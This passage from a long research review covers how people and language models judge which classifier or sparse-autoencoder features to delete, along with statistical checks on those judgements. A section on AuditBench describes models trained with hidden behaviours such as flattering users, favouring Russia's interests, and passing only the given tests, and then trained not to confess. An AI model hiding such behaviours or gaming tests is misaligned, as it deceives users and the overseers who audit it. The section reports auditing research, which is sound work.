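The second study used a real model. Wu and colleagues recruited 25 students and researchers who knew some machine learning and gave each a classifier trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 features, each a word or a phrase of two or three words. Each participant judged the 56 words most informative about the label. The system retrained the model after every deletion, and for each word it reported an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses) on another 100 reviews.

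| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 100 reviews used for feedback | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on 2,500 unseen reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants improved the score they could see, but the score that mattered, on unseen reviews, fell by an average of 0.011. Wu and colleagues could not distinguish this fall from zero (p = 0.23). The printed standard deviation of 0.019 doesn't fit that test, since across 25 people it would put the average change nearly three standard errors below zero.

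Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rows to overfitting, meaning that people had tuned the model to the particular reviews behind the feedback. That explanation doesn't quite fit how people chose words to delete. On average, each person deleted 28 words, and 14 of those deletions agreed with the scores. About 13 would have agreed if the 28 words had been picked at random. Participants later rated the importance of the scores at 1.96 out of 5, and that of a word's emotional meaning at 4.24.

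The experiment's design also limited how much good judgement could affect the results. Deleting 28 of the 6,460 features removes less than 0.5% of them, and a participant who deleted "awful" could leave "awful film" in place. The unseen reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, where even a feature with no causal link to the label can still help predict it.

To test whether the result held elsewhere, the researchers simulated 97,200 editing sessions. Some simulated users followed only the emotional meaning of words, some followed only the scores, and some mixed the two in the same proportions as the real participants. The simulated users edited classifiers of film reviews, tweets and spam, trained with three algorithms on 500 to 5,000 examples. None of the three groups reliably improved the models. On average, the edits slightly improved models trained on 500 examples and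 slightly worsened those trained on 5,000. Edits also improved models deliberately made extremely simple, but those models still performed poorly.

The users who ignored the scores gained nothing either, and they can't have overfitted to feedback they didn't use. This suggests that the main problem was how little there was to gain.

Wu and colleagues limit their claim to adding and removing word features in text classification, and they explicitly do not claim that interactive machine learning fails. Their participants got no explanation of how the model worked and had no stake in the outcome. The dictionary of emotional words was also crude. For example, it rates "Oscar" as neutral, which is wrong for film reviews.

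### Word clouds for hidden features

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had people judge features inside a neural network instead of words in its input. Each classifier computed 30 features from a text and based its answer on them. For each feature, ten crowdworkers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, such as "love love" and "loves his", and said which answer the cloud supported, if any. In most of the tasks, the researchers deleted a feature if the majority disagreed with how the model used it. They then refitted the last layer on the original training data.

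The first experiment tested whether people could interpret the word clouds. The researchers trained classifiers on very little data, so that some features would be bad, and used the workers' answers to sort the 30 features into a best, a middle and a worst ten. For restaurant reviews, deleting the best ten lowered F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, deleting the middle ten lowered it to 0.710, and deleting the worst ten raised it to 0.743. The workers' ranking therefore matched the features' effects on performance. The ranking failed for a recurrent network, where deleting the middle ten did more harm than deleting the best. The researchers suspect that their word clouds misrepresented that network's features.

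The other two experiments used training data with known faults. The table gives averages over three models for each task. In the first two rows the researchers deleted the worst ten features, and in the others they followed the majority vote.

| Task | Deleted, of 30 | F1 on similar texts | Effect on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 10 | 0.732 → 0.743 | – |
| Product categories | 10 | 0.829 → 0.821 | – |
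| Surgeon or nurse | 11 | 0.950 → 0.934 | Gender gap 0.250 → 0.163 |
| Abusive language | 12 | 0.783 → 0.770 | Gender gap 0.232 → 0.303 |
| Atheist or Christian posts | 14 | 0.853 → 0.828 | F1 on other websites 0.731 → 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | 6 | 0.862 → 0.856 | F1 on music reviews 0.695 → 0.701 |

The gender gap is the absolute difference between the overall false positive rate and the rate for texts that mention men, plus the same difference for texts that mention women. In the surgeon and nurse task, a false positive is a surgeon whom the model classifies as a nurse.

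The clearest success was with the religious posts. The classifier had learned to recognise atheists by names that recurred in the training posts, such as Keith and Gregg, and those names were useless on other websites. There were fewer irrelevant features to find with the clothing reviews. One deleted feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in happy reviews of children's clothes but have little to do with music.

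The deletions made the abuse classifier worse, widening its gender gap by nearly a third. Its training data wrongly associated women with abuse, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers saw abuse in a feature's word cloud, judged the feature relevant and kept it. The researchers had told them not to treat gendered words as evidence, but that didn't help when a feature mixed gender with abuse. Refitting may then have moved weight from the deleted features onto the mixed ones, which would explain why the gap grew, though the researchers didn't test this.

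One person also tried a cruder rule, going through the word clouds again and deleting every feature in which gendered words were prominent, whatever else it detected. On the abuse data, this removed 18 of the 30 features and narrowed the gap to 0.205, but F1 fell to 0.743. On the surgeon and nurse data, where the crowd had kept features for phrases like "she supervises nursing students", the second pass brought the gap down to 0.118 with almost no loss in F1, which was 0.933.

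### Keyboards with cats

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) made the judgement easier still. Their image classifiers base each answer on a picture's scores for named concepts, such as "whiskers" or "thorns", and a person can delete a concept by setting its weight to zero.

The researchers built nine tasks, each designed to mislead the model. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards had no cats. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class. The researchers asked them to remove anything that might stop the model from working in the real world, and suggested removing concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. The volunteers saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they removed 3.65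 concepts and spent 34 seconds per task.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletions | 60.4% |
| Volunteers' deletions | 71.9% |
| Deletions chosen one by one using test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining on pictures like the test pictures | 82.4% |

The random deletions and the ones chosen with test data were equal in number to each volunteer's, so the gain came from which concepts people picked. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the tasks, but only 8 improved it in every task.

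The results vary a lot between tasks. On keyboards with cats, the volunteers raised accuracy from 52 to 79 per cent. On televisions that always came with a fireplace, they raised it by only 4 points, but the choice based on test data raised it by only 6, so those ten concepts offered little room for improvement. On couches with cats, the volunteers reached 75 per cent, while the choice based on test data reached 88. On cars in snow, the volunteers did better, reaching 78 per cent compared with 74. This is possible because the method based on test data picks concepts one at a time.

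### When human deletions help

The three studies conflict less than they seem to. In the FIND experiments, F1 on texts like the training texts fell in five of the six tasks, and Wu and colleagues also found no gain on such texts. Benefits appeared when the test data broke a pattern in the training data, or when the aim was to remove a bias. These results are consistent with people mostly deleting cues that are real but unwanted. The one gain on texts like the training texts came with 500 training reviews, and Wu and colleagues' simulations also showed small gains at that size. The link between small training sets and gains is loose, since the product classifier had only 100 training examples and its F1 still fell slightly.

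How obvious the cue is seems to matter too. People don't need expert knowledge to see that a cat isn't part of a keyboard. The volunteers also knew that each model had a fault, whereas the people who edited the film-review classifier were looking at words like "worst" and "life" in a model with no particular fault.

The kind of feature may also matter. A named concept or a word cloud covers many inputs, and deleting ten of 30 features changes a model substantially. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues credit their success partly to having workers judge the model as a whole, whereas other systems ask for reactions to one prediction at a time. That's a reasonable guess, but the studies differ in all of these respects at once and none varied them separately, so nobody can say which matters most.

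None of these studies deliberately included a suppressor, or a mediator that looks irrelevant. They show that people can remove irrelevant features, but not that people can recognise when a feature only looks irrelevant.

### Useful words that look absurd

The best evidence on this comes from Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews, 200,000 for each of five kinds of product, and looked for words whose weights seem wrong. "Problems" counted towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no problems". "Fit" counted towards a negative one, because people complain when a car part doesn't fit but seldom mention it when it does. The classifiers ignored very common words, and lists of these usually include "no", so "no problems" may have been reduced to "problems".

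Each classifier had an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews, and the researchers used only words whose removal made a model significantly worse, so the words' importance was not an accident of a small sample. The researchers showed these words to 300 people and asked whether each one pointed to a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

People who saw only the word got the direction right half the time, no better than chance. In a quarter of cases, they both got the direction right and agreed that the system should use the word. So in half the cases where they guessed the direction correctly, they would still have rejected a feature that the model needed. Qu and colleagues chose the words because they were puzzling, so this isn't an error rate for features in general. But an overseer's list will contain some puzzling features, and she will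 be most tempted to delete those.

Another group could read 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained the word. This helped them think of situations in which people would use it, but it didn't significantly improve their judgement of its direction. The equal split may explain this, since someone who sees as many complaints about problems as reports of no problems can't tell which is more common. Showing people how often the word appeared in each kind of review did help, though their confidence stayed near the middle of the scale whatever they saw.

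People also invent explanations where none exist. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as though a model had found them important, and participants made up reasons why. An overseer's plausible explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

A language model used as the overseer may judge words the same way people do. To find puzzling words automatically, the researchers used BART, a language model from 2019, to rate how positive each word sounded. Across 600 words, its ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with people's. Because of this similarity, BART was good at predicting which words would confuse people but would be a poor judge of whether to keep them. Today's models capture far more about how customers write, and might well work out why "problems" is a good sign. An overseer should test a model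 on words like these before relying on it.

### What a feature's description leaves out

The features discussed so far were words, or came with a reasonably faithful picture of what they respond to. Someone has to write a description for each feature from a sparse autoencoder, usually based on the passages that activate it most. Those passages show what triggers the feature, but not how it affects the model's answer.

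*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about war. The feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains both observations. An overseer who had read only the sentences that activate the feature would have labeled it a business feature.

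Researchers compared two descriptions of each of 100 autoencoder features, one based on the passages and one based on the words that the feature promotes. All the descriptions had passed accuracy tests.

| How the two descriptions compare | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They match | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The one based on output is broader | 23% |
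| They have no clear relation | 13% |

One feature activated on political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. An overseer of a news classifier might keep the feature if it were described as being about political events, but delete it if it were described as being about units of time. The SHIFT overseers had some protection against this because they looked at both the passages and the words affected by each deletion. Many published descriptions are based on passages alone, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such descriptions were generally worse at capturing a feature's effect on the model's output.

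People can also misjudge features in image models by assuming that a feature responds to whatever is at the spot where software shows it is active. These models mix information from across the picture, so the cause may be somewhere else. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that for many features, the parts of the image that cause the activation differ from the place where it appears. An overseer could delete a feature as "background" because it is active beside the object, even though the object caused the activation.

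A feature can also respond less reliably than its description suggests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took features from an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and had a language model write ten new texts resembling the passages that activated each one. A feature for watermelons, for instance, should respond to new sentences about watermelons. Most features did respond reliably, but of 1,347 that scored high on interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. These failures weren't caused by poorly matched texts. Raters who didn't know which texts had activated the feature judged 79 per cent of those that hadn't to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of those that had.

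That is about 6 per cent of the features. The true share could be higher, because the researchers had to leave out rare features and ones that depend on a long stretch of text. Autoencoders with more features also did worse on average.

If an overseer deletes a feature called "female pronouns" that responds to only half of them, the model will go on handling the other half as before. She could not have learned this from the passages she read, since they include only cases where the feature responded. Tian and colleagues mention one known cause, feature absorption, in which a general feature does not respond when a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for mathematics may not respond to algebra if algebra has its own feature. To delete everything about mathematics, the overseer would have to find both.

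An overseer can judge every feature on her list correctly and still have no way to delete the property she objects to, because in some cases there may be no suitable feature for it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model has to keep track of which names appear and in what order. When two such properties were present together, autoencoders trained on these sentences tended to learn features only for the one with the larger signal, even if the difference was slight. They also tended to split a simple either-or property, such as which name comes first, into many features with no clear interpretation. The study used small autoencoders on one artificial task, but it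 reproduced both effects in toy models, which suggests that they aren't peculiar to GPT-2.

### Letting one cause explain away another

Even with perfect descriptions, an overseer has to draw inferences from the fact that a feature is on her list. In the earlier example, the model needs 50 of the 75 listed features to recognise jobs, so before she reads a feature's description, the chance that the model needs it is 2/3. If she then sees that the feature looks gendered, that is enough to explain why it is on the list, and the chance drops to 1/2, an effect statisticians call explaining away. The same thing happened in the example of the two coins and the bell.

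If she leaves the chance that the model needs the feature at 2/3, she will be too reluctant to delete gendered features. If she instead assumes that gender alone explains why the feature is there, she in effect puts the chance at zero, and half of the gendered features she deletes will be ones the model needed.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference with invented systems of causes and effects. In Rottman and Hastie (2016), *Do people reason rationally about causally related events?*, people learned from examples how three events were related, then judged how likely one event was given the others. Their answers usually moved in the right direction. But when two causes shared an effect, learning that one had occurred often didn't reduce how likely they thought the other cause was by enough. This suggests that people make the first mistake, at least when they know how the causes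 and the effect are connected. An overseer often doesn't know this, because nobody has told her how the list was made.

The crowdworkers who kept the feature for "she supervises nursing students" made a mistake closer to the second one, with the roles reversed. They saw that the feature was about nursing and apparently didn't check whether it was also about gender. Both properties were visible in the word cloud, so they only had to look further, not infer anything.

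Language models have done better than people on some tasks of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on questions about two causes and their common effect. GPT-4o's and Claude's answers were often closer to the correct probabilities than people's, while GPT-3.5 did badly. Newer models have since replaced all four. The questions also identified the causes and the effect, whereas a model judging features from a list would first have to realise that being on the list is itself a common effect.

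## Checks on the overseer's choice of features

An overseer can't spot every suppressor or mediator by reading passages, but she can catch some of her mistakes by testing her verdicts. The table lists the checks in roughly the order she would use them. Researchers have tried a few of them on feature deletion. The others are proposals drawn from statistics or the earlier examples, and nobody has yet shown that they work on features.

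| Check | Mistake it can catch | What it needs | Tried on feature deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down each feature's causal role | An assumption nobody noticed making | Knowledge of how the data arose | No |
| Ask several overseers separately | One person's slip | More people or models | Yes, with majority votes |
| Ask what the property influences | Deleting a cause as a mere correlate | Knowledge of the subject | No |
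| Measure association alone and given other features | Deleting a suppressor | Labelled training data | Association alone only |
| Delete singly and in groups | Missing shared paths and duplicates | Training data | In part |
| Compare with other features of equal effect | Crediting judgement for what any deletion would do | Training data | With equal numbers only |
| Compare results before and after refitting | Overlooking damage or substitutes | Training data | Yes |
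| Test on examples that separate cue from signal | Keeping the cue or losing the signal | Some labelled counterexamples | Yes |
| Plant features with known roles | Trusting a poor overseer | Features whose role is certain | No |
| Analyse sensitivity | Ignoring influences that were not on the list | A regression | No |
| Edit the input | Blaming a cue that the model ignores | A model that can edit text | On text patterns only |

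### Writing down each feature's causal role

Before deleting any features, the overseer writes a sentence for each one stating where it comes from and how it affects the answer, such as "Nurses write tersely because of their job, and this feature passes that on." Each sentence implies predictions that she can test.

| Written role | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Reveals gender and nothing else | Among women, it is equally active for nurses and professors |
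| Corrects another feature | It predicts the job only among biographies with the same value of the other feature |
| Passes on an earlier feature | Deleting the earlier feature changes its activation |
| Predicts the job only because of sampling | It stops predicting the job in biographies collected another way |

The data may not allow every test. For example, the SHIFT training set had no female professors, so the overseers could not have tested the prediction about gender.

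Some causal roles, such as confounder and mediator, can imply the same patterns in the data. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, recommends using timing to help tell them apart. In his example, researchers want to know how exercise affects heart disease and have measured body mass at the same time as exercise. Heavy people may find exercise harder, which would make body mass a confounder, but exercise also changes body mass, which would make it a mediator. If the researchers also measured body mass a year earlier, they can use that measurement instead, because later exercise can't have affected it.

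A biography has no earlier measurement, so the overseer can't use this method to learn how a property relates to the job. Inside the model, however, a feature in layer 2 can influence one in layer 4 while the model processes an input text, but not the other way round. Her claims about the model's computation are therefore easier to test than her claims about the world.

### Asking more than one overseer

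Suppose each overseer correctly deletes a spurious feature 90 per cent of the time and wrongly deletes a needed one 30 per cent of the time. If three overseers make their mistakes independently, a majority vote deletes 97 per cent of the spurious features and 22 per cent of the needed ones. If all three must agree, they delete only 3 per cent of the needed features, but also only 73 per cent of the spurious ones.

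Overseers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a feature that looks irrelevant to one person will look irrelevant to others. In the FIND experiments, majorities of ten workers kept features that mixed gender with the task. Votes are therefore most useful for finding features that overseers disagree about, and those features deserve further tests before anyone deletes them.

One of the overseers could be a language model. Karvonen and colleagues used one to filter 50 features that an automatic method had already selected, and it rated most of them interpretable. Across autoencoders, the scores before and after this filter correlated at 0.81. The filter seems to have changed little, but this doesn't show whether the model would have rejected a feature that only looked irrelevant.

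### Two questions for a partly known graph

An overseer will rarely know the full causal graph. Epidemiologists have the same problem, and in 2011 VanderWeele and Shpitser proposed the disjunctive cause criterion, a rule that requires much less knowledge. Under this rule, the analyst controls for every variable that comes before the treatment and is a cause of the treatment, the outcome, or both.

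If any set of the measured variables is enough to remove confounding, the set the rule selects is guaranteed to be enough too. *Confounder Selection* (2022) makes clear that the guarantee depends on this condition. The rule can't make up for an essential variable that the researchers failed to measure.

In Pearl's example about smoking, seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor cancer, so the rule leaves it out and avoids M-bias. In the drug example with unrecorded social status, the rule includes weight because it affects recovery, whereas a rule that accepted only common causes would leave it out.

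VanderWeele's 2019 version adds two qualifications. The analyst should leave out any variable known to be an instrument, such as the college lottery, because including it can amplify bias. The analyst should also include stand-ins for unmeasured common causes, although these don't always reduce bias.

Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, welcomes the rule but notes that it can select redundant variables. If it is unclear whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, he suggests reporting the results with and without it.

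When applied to features, the rule works best for models whose inputs are facts about a person. In the pneumonia data, for example, asthma influences both the treatment and the risk of death, so a hospital that wants to estimate the effect of intensive care should control for asthma.

The rule hardly applies to biographies. Their words come after the job and don't cause it, so an overseer who followed the rule literally would have no reason to keep "ward" or any other word. She could apply the rule to gender, which influences the job, and would then have to control for gender. She could do so by training the model with gender as an input and then averaging it out, if the data contained enough male nurses and female professors.

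The exception for instruments could do harm. In the medical-word example, the length of a biography affects the word count and has no other connection with the job, so it looks like an instrument. An overseer who dropped it for that reason would lose the correction that makes the model accurate. The rule assumes that the treatment comes before the outcome, but here the job influences the word count.

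In a version for features, the overseer might ask whether the property a feature responds to influences the label, the intended signal or anything that another kept feature responds to. For length, the answer is yes because length influences the word count. A yes would only be a reason to test the feature before deleting it. This version has no guarantee, and it may flag too many features to be much help, since gender and age influence much of what people write.

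### Tests on the training data

The overseer next measures how strongly each feature predicts the label, first by itself and then after accounting for the other features. Comparing the two measurements can reveal a suppressor, such as the length feature in the medical-word example.

VanderWeele describes a similar difference among automatic methods for choosing controls. Some methods add or remove variables one at a time, taking the others into account at each step. These methods end with a sufficient set of controls if they start from a sufficient set and make no statistical errors, though adding variables also requires some technical assumptions. Methods that score each variable separately have no such guarantee.

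The overseer should compare probabilities rather than the weights of a logistic classifier, because leaving out a feature can change the other weights even without confounding. Suppose a word raises the chance that a biography is a nurse's from 20 to 50 per cent among short biographies and from 50 to 80 per cent among long ones. It multiplies the odds by 4 in both groups. If the groups are the same size and the word is equally common in both, it raises the chance from 35 to 65 per cent overall, which multiplies the odds by 3.4. Leaving out length therefore changes the word's weight by more than 10 per cent, a common threshold for calling a variable a confounder, even though length and the word are unrelated.

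Importance scores cannot replace this comparison. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that a feature's prominence, rather than how informative it is about the task, drives many explanations of deep learning models.

The comparison fails when the cue predicts the label perfectly, as gender did in the SHIFT training set.

Deleting features in groups can reveal features that single deletions miss, such as two that duplicate each other. Testing every pair of the 55 features deleted from Pythia would take 1,485 runs. Deleting each feature by itself, then deleting all 55 and restoring them one at a time, takes only about 110 runs. If two features are duplicates, restoring either one brings back the right answer. This method can still miss features that matter only in certain combinations.

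The overseer also needs a comparison group. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares deleting chosen features with deleting the same number of random ones. Those random deletions had almost no effect on Pythia, so matching the number of features is not enough. A fairer comparison uses features that, when deleted one at a time, change the loss about as much as the chosen features do.

On Pythia, too few influential features remain for that. Deleting 55 of the 67 at random would still be informative, since it would spare only about two of the 12 features the overseers kept. The researchers would have to score this test on balanced biographies, because the best features to keep on the training set include the gender features.

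Finally, the overseer compares accuracy before and after refitting. On familiar data, the pattern narrows down what happened.

| After deletion | After refitting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hardly falls | Little change | The feature did little, or others duplicate it |
| Accuracy falls | It recovers | Other features carry the same information |
| Accuracy falls | It stays low | The model lost information that it can't replace |

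If accuracy recovers, the information could be the intended signal or substitutes for the cue. The training data can't show which.

### A few male nurses

Examples in which the cue and the signal disagree, such as male nurses, can settle that question. The number an overseer needs depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Pythia's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent after the deletions. Testing each version of the classifier on about a dozen biographies from that group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Distinguishing the overseers' 76.0 per cent from the automatic selection's 62.9 would take about 190 biographies per version. Using the same biographies to test both versions would usually reduce these numbers.

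A small evaluation set can show whether deleting the chosen features worked, but not which of two reasonable selections is better. An overseer who keeps adjusting her choices until the score on that set improves will overfit to it.

She should also check accuracy for each group separately, because a rise in the average can hide a loss among female professors. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that pooling different kinds of examples often produced the common pattern in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on new data. The pattern did not hold in some coherent subsets of those examples.

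### Planting features with known roles

All these checks test the deletions. A developer can also test the overseer by adding to her list some features whose roles are already known, without telling her which they are. Some should be spurious and others needed by the model. The needed ones should include suppressors and mediators that look irrelevant, which the studies of human judgement left out. No published experiment seems to have tested an overseer of feature deletion this way.

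Suppose an overseer deletes 9 of 10 planted spurious features and 3 of 10 planted needed ones. She also deletes 55 of 67 real features, the same number as in the Pythia experiment. If she judges real features as well as planted ones and $N$ of the 67 are needed, then

$$0.9\,(67 - N) + 0.3\,N = 55$$

so $N$ is 8.8. About 9 of the real features were needed, and she deleted 30 per cent of them, or between 2 and 3. The same figures imply that she kept about 6 spurious features, so nearly half of the 12 survivors should have gone.

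In general, if she deletes a share $s$ of the planted spurious features, $n$ of the planted needed ones and $d$ of the real ones, then

$$\text{share of real features that are needed} = \frac{s-d}{s-n}$$

Epidemiologists use an equivalent formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the correction can give a negative number, which is impossible for a share of a population.

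With only ten planted features of each kind, the overseer could easily get such a number. The table shows how the result changes if one decision about a planted feature is different.

| Planted spurious deleted | Planted needed deleted | Real features needed | Needed features lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −2.8 | – |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
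| 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 17.1 | 5.1 |

The full uncertainty is larger. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 56 to nearly 100 per cent for a result of 9 out of 10, and 7 to 65 per cent for 3 out of 10. At the extremes, either none of the 67 features was needed, or 34 were and she deleted 22 of them.

With 100 plants of each kind and the same rates, the range narrows to 0–16 needed features, with at most about 6 lost. More plants can't remove all the uncertainty, because chance also affects how many of the 67 real features she deletes. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, the estimate of 9 would have a standard error of about 4.

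*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) describes the same difficulty in an antibody survey. About 1.5 per cent of people tested positive, but so did 3 of 371 samples known to be negative. With so few known negative samples, false positives could have accounted for every positive result, and nearly all the confidence intervals for prevalence included zero.

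Ten planted features of each kind are enough to identify a very poor overseer, such as one who deletes eight of the ten needed ones, but not to usefully estimate how many mistakes she made on the real list.

### Do planted features resemble real ones?

The calculation also assumes that the overseer is equally good at judging planted and real features. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the same assumption when it applies the correction to an AI judge that decides whether two items from peer reviews are similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the correction depends on these rates holding for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

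The result changes a great deal if needed features are harder to recognise on the real list. For example, if the overseer deletes 60 per cent of the needed features on that list instead of 30, then about 18 of the 67 were needed, and she deleted 11 of them.

One way to make planted features is to train classifiers on data with a deliberate spurious cue. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, an online post, recommends such classifiers as a testbed for interpretability. The cues may be too obvious, though, such as cats on keyboards. Another way is to take real features from a task with plenty of balanced data, where trial deletions have already shown which ones the model needs. These features look more natural but come from a different task.

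Developers could also use language models with known faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each model on either conversations showing its behaviour or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 used various tools to try to identify each behaviour.

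With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. With them, the agent's successes on one type of model that was sceptical of AI regulation rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts.

In another case, the agent failed to use good evidence. The model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The agent saw autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems but kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. An overseer could likewise have an accurate description of a feature and still misjudge its role.

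AuditBench measures whether an agent can name a behaviour, but a developer could adapt it to test how well an overseer chooses features to delete. The overseer would try to remove the behaviour by deleting features, and the developer would measure how much of the behaviour remains and what else the model has lost. This is feasible because autoencoders already exist for the underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B. However, the benchmark specifies the behaviour but not each feature's role in it, so the developer could score the overseer's whole selection more easily than its verdict on each feature.

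The results also depend heavily on how researchers plant a fault. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge by themselves. The models also had quirks that predated this training, so an overseer could remove a genuine fault and get no credit for it. A developer should therefore plant faults in several ways and be wary if the overseer's error rates differ between them.

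### How strong would a missing influence have to be?

After the deletions, the overseer still has to consider influences that never appeared on her list, such as features just below the cut-off and whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong such an influence would have to be to change her conclusion.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, express omitted-variable bias in terms of shares of variation. Suppose an analyst regresses an outcome $Y$ on a variable $X$ and leaves out $Z$. Let $R^2_X$ be the share of the variation in $X$ that $Z$ explains, and $R^2_Y$ the share of the variation in $Y$ that $Z$ explains after $X$ has explained what it can. Then

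$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_X}{1-R^2_X}}\;\times\;\frac{\mathrm{sd}(Y \text{ after } X)}{\mathrm{sd}(X)}$$

In the wage example, ability explains 25 per cent of the variation in schooling and 16 per cent of the variation in wages that schooling leaves unexplained. The formula gives a bias of 0.2, which equals the rise in the weight on schooling, from 0.3 to 0.5, when the overseer deleted ability and refitted the model.

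An overseer who doesn't know what is missing can calculate the robustness value. This is the share that a hidden variable would have to explain of both $X$ and the remaining variation in $Y$ to account for the whole weight on $X$:

$$\mathrm{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad f^2=\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $Y$ that $X$ explains. Schooling alone explains 25 per cent of the variation in wages, so the robustness value is 43 per cent. Ability falls below that on both counts, so it can't account for the whole weight on schooling, although it accounts for two-fifths of it.

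Cinelli and Hazlett apply this to a survey of people from Darfur. Those injured in attacks on their villages were somewhat more in favour of peace. Injury explained only 2.2 per cent of the remaining variation in attitudes, which gives a robustness value of about 14 per cent. They compared possible hidden variables with gender, which they expected to be one of the strongest predictors of who was injured. A hidden variable three times as strong as gender would still leave about a third of the estimated effect.

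The reverse question may be more useful to an overseer. Suppose a feature has zero weight in a simple regression, with all variables scaled to a variance of one, and she takes this as evidence that it is irrelevant. A hidden variable could be masking a true weight of 0.2, but only if it explained about 18 per cent of the variation in both the feature and the label. She then has to decide whether any variable missing from her list could be that strong.

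The overseer can't judge how much a hidden variable could change an estimated effect simply by comparing it with the features she can see. In a simulation, Cinelli and Hazlett gave a hidden variable the same strength as an observed one and gave the treatment no true effect. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. An informal comparison with the observed variable suggested that the hidden one could reduce this only to 0.31, while their formal method correctly gave zero. The informal comparison fails partly because the treatment is a collider, and holding it fixed distorts the observed variable's apparent strength.

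According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), earlier methods of sensitivity analysis can mislead when the observed controls are correlated with the omitted variables. Features inside one model are often correlated, so this warning applies to checks on the overseer's choice of features.

The method is easy to apply. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett describe software that needs only the figures in an ordinary regression table, and show that treating several hidden variables as one doesn't understate the bias. But the formulas are for linear regression, and most classifiers aren't linear. The autoencoder's error term is also hard to account for with this method, because it could contain much of the information about the label even if it is a small part of the activations.

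Cinelli and Hazlett decline to name a robustness value that is high enough for every study, because the value needed depends on what the researchers know about the causes at work. They also point out that collecting more data doesn't make a result more robust to hidden variables.

### Checking by editing the text

*UNMASK*, which edits texts to test whether a classifier depends on a pattern, automates much of this checking. It keeps only patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, and its edits must leave the correct label unchanged.

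On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT depended on 9 of the 10 patterns identified, and RoBERTa on only 6. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of the associated label by 10, but neither model reliably depended on it. An overseer who judged features by their correlation with the label would have wrongly concluded that both models did. Assuming that RoBERTa depended on the same patterns as BERT would have led to further mistakes.

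The researchers also tested the method on sentiment classification, where the words that predict the label are the intended signal. Thirteen such words or patterns from two collections of reviews appeared often enough to test, and the method flagged none of them. An overseer would want this result because it protects features that carry the signal. But it doesn't prove that the classifier ignored those words, because an edit that removes "great" has to keep the review positive and may substitute another positive word with the same effect.

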